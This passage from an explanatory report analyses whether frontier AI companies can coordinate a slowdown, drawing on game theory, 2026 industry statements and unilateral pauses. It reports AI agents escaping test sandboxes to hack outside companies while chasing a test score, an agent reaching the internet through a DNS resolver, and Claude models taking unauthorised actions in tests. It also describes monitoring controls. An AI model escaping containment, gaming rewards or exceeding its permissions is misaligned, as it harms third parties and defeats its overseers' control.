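# Whether competing private AI companies can carry out a coordinated slowdown or pause

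## What a coordinated pause is and what it requires

In a coordinated pause, several competing developers temporarily stop training or releasing the most capable AI models under shared conditions. These companies are called frontier developers because their models are at or near the highest current level of ability. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. Chinese companies such as Alibaba are somewhat behind, but according to the July 2026 Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Chinese models that anyone can download are closing the gap. Several of the American companies said in 2026 that development may need to slow, and that none of them can slow alone.

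These companies train their models in data centres full of specialised chips, whose computing power the industry calls compute, and sell access to them. A better model wins customers and investors, some of them from rivals. A lead may also help a company pull further ahead, because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's own software. The end point of that trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

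People who want the option of slowing down mostly argue that AI capabilities are advancing faster than efforts to control them. The length of the software tasks that AI can finish alone has been doubling about every four months. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) contrasts this with the slow progress of regulation and of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Opponents answer that a slowdown would give China the lead. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites some critics who suspect that government intervention would mainly protect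 the profits of the leading firms.

### What stops, and who stops it

A pause halts work on more capable models, while a slowdown, which the companies call "pacing", lets that work continue at a lower rate. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the difference by how a company divides its compute. In a full pause, a company could use all of its compute to run existing models for customers. In one version of a slowdown, it would use at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. The company would keep earning revenue in both cases. A slowdown could still be fast by ordinary standards. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed a staff petition on pacing in July 2026, envisions a temporary reduction to a rate "still much faster than even today's", in a remark quoted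 in *The Pacing of the Frontier* by the blogger thezvi. The petition, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks for the tools to slow down later but does not ask for a slowdown now.

Halting release is a weaker measure than halting training. A company that only holds back a finished model can still use it privately to help develop the next one. Halting training stops that improvement but leaves older models on sale. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes doing both when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. The developer would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and withhold related research. Other developers would do the same once they heard of the failed test, and work would resume only when the models met set safety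 thresholds.

One company could do most of this alone right away. Anthropic grants that a unilateral pause "is achievable immediately", but expects it to change who leads the field and not much else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why. A laboratory that speeds up keeps all the benefit of its better odds of winning, while the added danger falls on every laboratory, so each goes faster than they would all choose together. In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research extends this to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down too, but by less than under a common limit. These durations are not forecasts, because they depend on assumed inputs, including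 a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Laboratories would still go too fast under less extreme assumptions, as long as there is a prize for arriving first.

How companies could stop together also depends on who runs AI development. It can range from decentralized private-led development, in which competing firms raise their own money and decide what to train and when, to centralized state-led development, in which a government directs the work and can order it to end. The usual model for state-led development is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme of that kind for AI. American development in 2026 is still close to the private-led end of the range.

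Alaga and Schuett's scheme comes in four versions that run along part of this scale:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under stated conditions.
- A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have agreed to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

An agreement to pause binds only the companies that join it, while a law can compel companies that would rather continue. An agreement may also violate antitrust law, which restricts deals among competitors.

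### Two firms, two games

In a small example of the problem an agreement has to overcome, two firms each choose whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent how well each firm does, with Firm A's result first.

| | Firm B pauses | Firm B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Firm A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If firm B pauses, firm A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone does not solve it, because a firm that is certain its rival will pause still does better by continuing.

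A penalty *f* for continuing reduces the payoff from continuing alone to 4 − *f*. Once *f* exceeds 1, this is less than the 3 from joint pausing, so joint pausing is stable, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to leave it. But joint racing also remains stable until *f* reaches 2. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, a firm that expects its rival to continue gets 0.5 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Only when *f* exceeds 2 is pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. Because *f* is the expected penalty, it depends on the chance of detection. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4 to make joint pausing stable and 8 to make pausing the better choice in every case.

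The rival can also punish cheating by starting to train again. Suppose the numbers in the table are monthly and the pause is to last a year. A firm that cheats from the first day gets 4 a month until the other notices and 2 a month after that, when both are racing. If both firms keep to the pause, each gets 3 a month throughout. Cheating from the start is therefore worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than six months. Cheating near the end is harder to deter in this way, because little joint restraint is left to lose. In a much fuller model of two profit-maximising firms, Fudenberg and Koh also find that the longer a firm can keep its internal capabilities hidden, the more it gains by breaking a pause.

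The risk of an accident that ruins the winner along with everyone else might lower the reward for continuing alone from 4 to 2.5, leaving the other numbers unchanged. A firm that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* then expects 3*p* from pausing and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from continuing. Pausing is better when *p* is above 0.8.

Each firm now pauses if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. Both firms may still race out of mutual suspicion, but verification, meaning checks that show each firm what the other is doing, can prevent this without fines.

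The checks need not be perfect either. A pause can tolerate more gaps in inspection when each company needs less confidence that the other will hold back. Accident risk would presumably make a joint race less attractive too, and if the value of a joint race drops from 2 to 1, about 67 percent confidence is enough. Katzke and Futerman, writing about states, assign 10 to joint restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to a joint race and 0 to holding back alone. With those values, a state should hold back if it is just over 11 percent sure that the other will too.

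### The dispute over which game it is

Axios calls the laboratories' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this for both companies and countries. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds the dangerous system. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, building alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. When *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), this is worse than a joint pause, and the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. For someone who thinks the loss in a catastrophe would equal the value of winning, the risk must be above 50 percent. If they think the loss would be nine times as large, it need only be above 10 percent. A commenter on the post suggested that *W* may be very large for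 a person in charge who expects advanced AI to defeat ageing, since they may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever.

Other models produce different games because they define the payoffs differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) obtains a prisoner's dilemma between rival economies by scoring each on its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. An economy that pauses alone therefore always loses ground, but the formula has no term for an accident. In the experiment behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a "Deadlock", in which two players who both cut corners do better than two who both play safe, so an agreement to play safe would benefit neither. Over a whole race, two safe players earn 59 points each, while two unsafe players earn 68 each but risk losing everything.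 Joint safety has the higher expected payoff once that risk passes about 13 percent.

Much of the hopeful literature is about states and does not fully apply to companies. Katzke and Futerman assume players that put their own survival first and fear military defeat, whereas a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested and could gain a great deal. But Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that care only about profit can restrain themselves if the danger to those profits is large enough. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At moderate levels, firms may either race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect of each other. At high levels, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. Nobody has measured which level of risk the real industry faces.

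The incentive to race also depends on the gap between competitors. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states and find that this incentive is strongest when they are nearly level. When the gap is wider, the leader may prefer to pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race.

Firms may also disagree about the risk, and so about the reward for continuing alone. If that reward is the accident-adjusted 2.5 for Firm A but still 4 for Firm B, B will continue whatever A does. A would pause if B did, but it knows B won't, so it continues too. One sceptical firm is enough to prevent the pause, and better inspection would only confirm to A that B is continuing. An agreement among companies with different views of the danger would therefore need penalties to deter the sceptical firms, as well as verification to reassure the worried ones.

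### Five questions for any pause

A private agreement and a government order look very different on paper, but both have to answer the same five questions.

1. Is the pause lawful? Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law, and a government that orders them to stop needs legal authority to do it.
2. Can compliance be seen? Companies that would gladly pause together may still race if they cannot tell what the others are training. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos.
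3. Can it be enforced? Somebody has to be able to make continuing cost more than it brings in, whether through fines, court orders or a credible threat to resume.
4. Whom does it cover? A capable developer outside the arrangement can take the lead while the others wait, which is why Anthropic's own conditions call for several well-resourced laboratories in several countries.
5. How does it start and end? The parties need to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides. Time itself can also wear a pause down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop advancing while their stock of chips keeps growing, so that a secret dash for the lead takes less time with every month that passes. In the paper's main example, voluntary cooperation lasts until shortly before the end of the nineteenth month.

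## The 2026 attempt by leading AI companies to agree on a slower pace

### The 2023 letter and the June essay

The best-known early call for a coordinated pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. No company paused. Google and Anthropic caught up with GPT-4 within a year, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July 2023.

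Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of that year were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a serious way, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers. This is a fair point about research, but the companies could also have used the time to work out how to check on one another. Arms-control inspections took decades to build, and starting in 2023 would have given the companies three more years.

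Anthropic itself raised the problem of inspections in its essay of June 4, 2026, on recursive self-improvement. It was the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Some of the press reported this as a call to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, described the company as urging an industrywide pause. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, had asked for less. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" and listed what a credible pause would need:

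- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

Anthropic also said it expected to slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

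A firm gives up little by making such a promise. In the two-firm game of the previous section, each firm does better if its rival pauses, whether or not it pauses itself. A firm that secretly intends to continue therefore has as much reason to declare its willingness to pause as a firm that means it. Rivals can learn more from a declaration if the firm also takes a burdensome step, such as opening its training runs to inspectors.

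### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of several competing laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. In a sentence that Reece (2026) quotes, they added that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks and strengthen oversight. They said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

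*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list from the first day, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The count passed 1,200 the next day. thezvi quotes an estimate of the share of each company's staff who had signed. It was made on the first evening and used slightly higher counts than those in the copy.

| Employer | Signatures on July 28 | Estimated share of staff |
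|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | no estimate |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn and are rough. The Google figure probably overstates support inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because people from other parts of Google signed too. Almost half of all signatures came from Anthropic, and xAI was the only notable absence.

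The seniority of the signatories is more striking than the percentages. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But they signed as individuals, which does not commit their companies to anything. OpenAI came close to a corporate endorsement when its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. He added that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development.

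Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories. He told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei went further on September 12. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", he wrote, and gave two reasons. First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he thought a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked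 computers.

Amodei proposed a slowdown, not a pause. Training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He said this might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

If the length of the tasks that AI can finish keeps doubling every four months, a year's delay amounts to three doublings, so the slower models would be managing one-week tasks when unrestrained models could handle eight-week ones. The speed limit needed for a given delay depends on how much time is left before the critical level. If that level is two years away at the current speed, gaining one year means working at two-thirds of that speed, and gaining two years means working at half. If it is only one year away, the same gains require half speed and one-third speed.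 Companies that agree on the delay but disagree about the time left would therefore want different limits.

Amodei set out his plan in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei's example of a suitable team is METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and his precedent is the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
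2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, admitting outside evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This will expose the company's failures to outsiders. The evaluators can reassure Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI's or Google's training runs until those companies admit evaluators too. Evaluators also check a company only against its own commitments, so they cannot tell whether it is going too fast until it has accepted a limit.

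The second step relaxes one of the June conditions. Favaro and Clark had wanted laboratories in several countries to stop together, but Amodei would let companies in democracies start without China. He expected they could gain time without losing the American lead, which presumably limits how long they can maintain a slower pace if Chinese companies do not slow down. He also conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The lawsuit *Buist v. Anthropic* concerns that legal problem.

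Within hours, the heads of rival companies responded on social media. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed that a slower pace was needed, Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). Musk's agreement mattered because his company had been missing from the July statement. OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks, and there were reports of talks on a joint safety body. Hassabis had his own proposal for an industry standards body.

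Companies that agree on a slower pace still have a lot to negotiate, including when it should end. Altman had said during the summer that AI companies might have to slow down so that society had time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Amodei mainly wanted time for alignment research. These aims are compatible, but they could be met at different times. Software makers might finish fixing the security flaws that a new model can exploit while researchers still cannot tell whether the model is trustworthy. Altman's reasoning would then allow the companies to speed up again, even though they should still wait according to Amodei's.

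### What the companies had signed by December

The companies' first joint document after the September essay was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on September 29, after a meeting with President Trump. The accord is one page long. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes four sets of practices for companies that build frontier models:

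- Internal controls track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology, assess its alignment and block it from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team manages these controls.
- An external auditor verifies that they work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reviews the auditor's reports and follows up on the problems they reveal.

These practices concern the safety of each company's own systems, and none of them limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. Several signatories already followed some of them. The shared premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The July signatories had started from nearly the opposite idea, that competition prevents a company from being careful enough by itself.

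The accord is also weak as a safety agreement. It is not legally binding and names no auditors, according to *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

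Parts of the text could still help a later slowdown. Company representatives are to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, which gives the rivals a standing forum, though not the joint safety body described in the earlier reports. The text also leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Auditors who already know a company's systems would be useful if the company later accepted a limit on its pace, although checking a safety filter is much easier than finding a hidden training run.

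In November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also turns his plan into an outline for legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep companies short of full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. Anthropic had taken what he called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hoped to formalise them over time. Amodei's emphasis had shifted since September, when he described the second step as coordination among companies, with government support. He now described it as governments and industry working together to govern the pace, and his next proposal was a law.

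By November, Anthropic's programme no longer included a pause. In a June essay, the company had said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did so. In November its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that careful developers can build it safely. He presented this as a view he had always held. The two positions are technically compatible, since a company can join a pause that it thinks unlikely and would not choose. But a rival or government that took the June essay as an offer to stop would have reason to ask whether the offer still stood.

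In early December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made further pledges by signing the Dumfries House Principles. These ten principles for responsible AI development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit devoted to British-American relations, drafted them. They commit the signatories to "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI.

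Of the five questions, the companies had made the most progress on how to check compliance. Anthropic had outside evaluators at work, and all five American frontier developers had endorsed external audits. The accord also covered the United States well, since xAI and Meta had both signed it, but no Chinese company had. The legal question remained open. The only means of enforcement was the moral pressure Trump had described, and nobody had agreed on what would start or end a slowdown, or who would decide.

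### Self-interest, vagueness and stopping alone

Critics soon pointed out that Anthropic had business reasons to want a slower race. It had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before the June essay, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, begins with this timing. Suspicion in China matters because a global pause would need Chinese laboratories to take part. By late September, Anthropic was laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

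Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Karpf agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and to entrusting so much power to Amodei in particular. Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or bending rules to suit itself. Amodei's plan partly meets Karpf's objection because it relies on outside evaluators and, since November, on legislation, though Amodei is still the one drafting the principles.

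Whether a slowdown favours the leader depends on its terms. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and both accept a rule halving their rate of progress. The gap in capability stays the same, but the rival now needs a year to reach Anthropic's present level, so the lead in time doubles. If they agree instead to stop at Anthropic's present level, the rival keeps working at full speed and catches up in six months. Altman and Musk could therefore support a slower pace for the opposite commercial reason to Amodei's, to close the lead rather than extend it. Their support does not show that they would accept his terms, and negotiating the actual rule would probably be much harder than the exchange of posts in September.

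A self-interested agreement can still have value, since the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model restrain themselves only for profit. But self-interest does mean that rivals need to see the terms before they can judge the offer.

The vagueness of the proposals is therefore a practical problem as well as a matter of style. Nolan called the July statement "notably careful and slightly vague", and suggested that unsettled US policy might explain the wording. The vagueness was also useful, because a call for tools could attract both people who wanted to slow down at once and people who hoped never to need to. Amodei's essays were more definite about inspection, and his November outline at least says the law should contain a speed limit. But the companies' joint commitments were on auditing and internal controls, where each could comply without falling behind the others.

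The companies were also asking governments to help them stop something they could stop themselves. They argued that a firm that slowed down alone would lose the lead to a less cautious competitor, and Gan's model partly supports this. Anthropic adds that pausing alone would not create the wider deliberation it thinks is necessary.

That is a stronger argument against stopping completely than against slowing down a little. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* and is quoted above as thezvi, takes up this admission in *On Dario's Second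 Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic could exert much of the same influence from second or joint first place, it has less reason to race for the lead. Mowshowitz also considers the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" to be "woefully inadequate". If they are, spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

Amodei had argued in the November essay that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because the company has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, but not always. The two disagree most about how dangerous the work is. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and a company that believes this can justify staying ahead while it campaigns for a common limit. He also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not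 build AI safely, "we would stop".

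## Pauses that companies made alone

A company that pauses on its own makes no agreement with its rivals, so the antitrust law on agreements, covered in the next section, does not prevent the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused this way several times in 2026. Their pauses were short and partial, but they offer some evidence of what happens when a frontier developer holds back without any commitment from its competitors.

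### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on July 20 and shut down the agents responsible. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that thousands of agents had left their sandbox, a closed test environment, and hundreds had joined the attack. The company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use online tools. It also suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as a high test score, and may learn to cheat.

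*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a halt to "some aspects" of training. OpenAI continued smaller runs and evaluations during the halt. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until August 28, more than five weeks after the company discovered the attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

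OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments from the internet and from one another, and to expand its monitoring. If the new system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company that monitored all its work this way would have about 17 percent less capacity for the work. This small slowdown would continue after the pause ended.

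On September 20, a gap in the new controls let an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reach a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions were clearer than a fixed number of weeks, but OpenAI alone decided when it had met them.

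### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in April but kept models of that class from the public until June 9, partly because they were so good at getting past cybersecurity defences, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The version it then released, Claude Fable 5, blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It still topped every major benchmark after the two-month delay, The Next Web reports.

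A less visible pause followed in the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments. By September 1, it had resumed most of this training but was keeping some environments paused until they had manual review or better monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Reassigned teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs.

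The timing of Anthropic's disclosure shows how little rivals may know about one another. OpenAI announced its pause on August 18. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. The two pauses probably overlapped, so for part of the summer each company may have been holding back while the public, and perhaps its rival, assumed it was training at full speed. A company that didn't know its rival had paused could not have treated that pause as a reason to extend its own.

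On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. He said the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) notes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

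News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a training delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions both. The six-week figure applies to pretraining.

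| Company | Period in 2026 | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April to June 9 | Public release of Mythos-class models | Partly their hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Two weeks from late July; largest run held until August 28 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Several weeks after incidents in July | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments and some cybersecurity tests | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
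| OpenAI | From early August into September | Parts of the development and release of Astra, a new model | Possible "Critical" hacking ability |
| OpenAI | From late September | Training of its most advanced models | Sandbox escape on September 20 |
| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Higher standard of alignment and security |

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that could slow it down repeatedly. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would keep its capability research one model behind almost all the time, while a 14-day wait would do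 so only about 15 percent of the time.

### Safety policies as a pause mechanism

Some frontier developers have written policies that could start a pause before anything goes wrong. The company defines a dangerous level of capability, lists the safeguards a model at that level needs, and undertakes not to proceed without them. OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

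- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It applied stricter controls without waiting for proof and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. By September 1, it had concluded that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a test in which models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

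The policy delayed a model while OpenAI worked on its safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result, all under pressure to release. The policy also did not catch the danger behind the July pause. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the agents that did attack were below that level. OpenAI had also left some training and test runs unmonitored. It has since promised to extend the framework's safeguards to training as well as release.

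Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a stronger promise, that the company would pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, whatever its competitors did. In 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this policy. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* called the policy one of the few existing constraints on any AI company and noted that Anthropic had kept to it so far. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, hoped that if Anthropic showed restraint without an economic loss, it would encourage other companies to do the same.

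In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Its revised policy still says it must delay development and release as needed if it is ahead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This requirement ends once Anthropic has such an argument or no longer has a lead.

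This replaces a promise to stop with a promise to delay only while Anthropic has a lead. In the two-firm game, it spares Anthropic the worst outcome, holding back while the other firm races ahead. The policy also calls for the least delay when the race is closest. A company with a two-week lead would have to delay for at most two weeks, however dangerous its model is. And since Anthropic cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, it has to guess how long its lead is.

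### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

In November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR had just published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on internal company data and estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

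The estimate is limited because well-specified tasks are the easiest to measure, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers accelerate. That may well be true, but it also means that a company can be open with an evaluator and still leave its rivals uncertain.

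On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, but the threshold applies either way.

Meeting it did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The February revision had removed the automatic pause, so the company had to either show that it had contained the risk or delay for as long as its lead lasted. The six-week delay became public 20 days after the filing, but Amodei attributed it to a new, higher standard for training the next generation of models and called the delay proactive. If he is right that it was voluntary, the policy did not cause Anthropic's longest training delay of the year either.

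If work now goes twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a six-week pause forgoes work that used to take twelve weeks. But a company that stopped completely for six weeks and worked at the new speed for the other 46 would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

### Investors and corporate form

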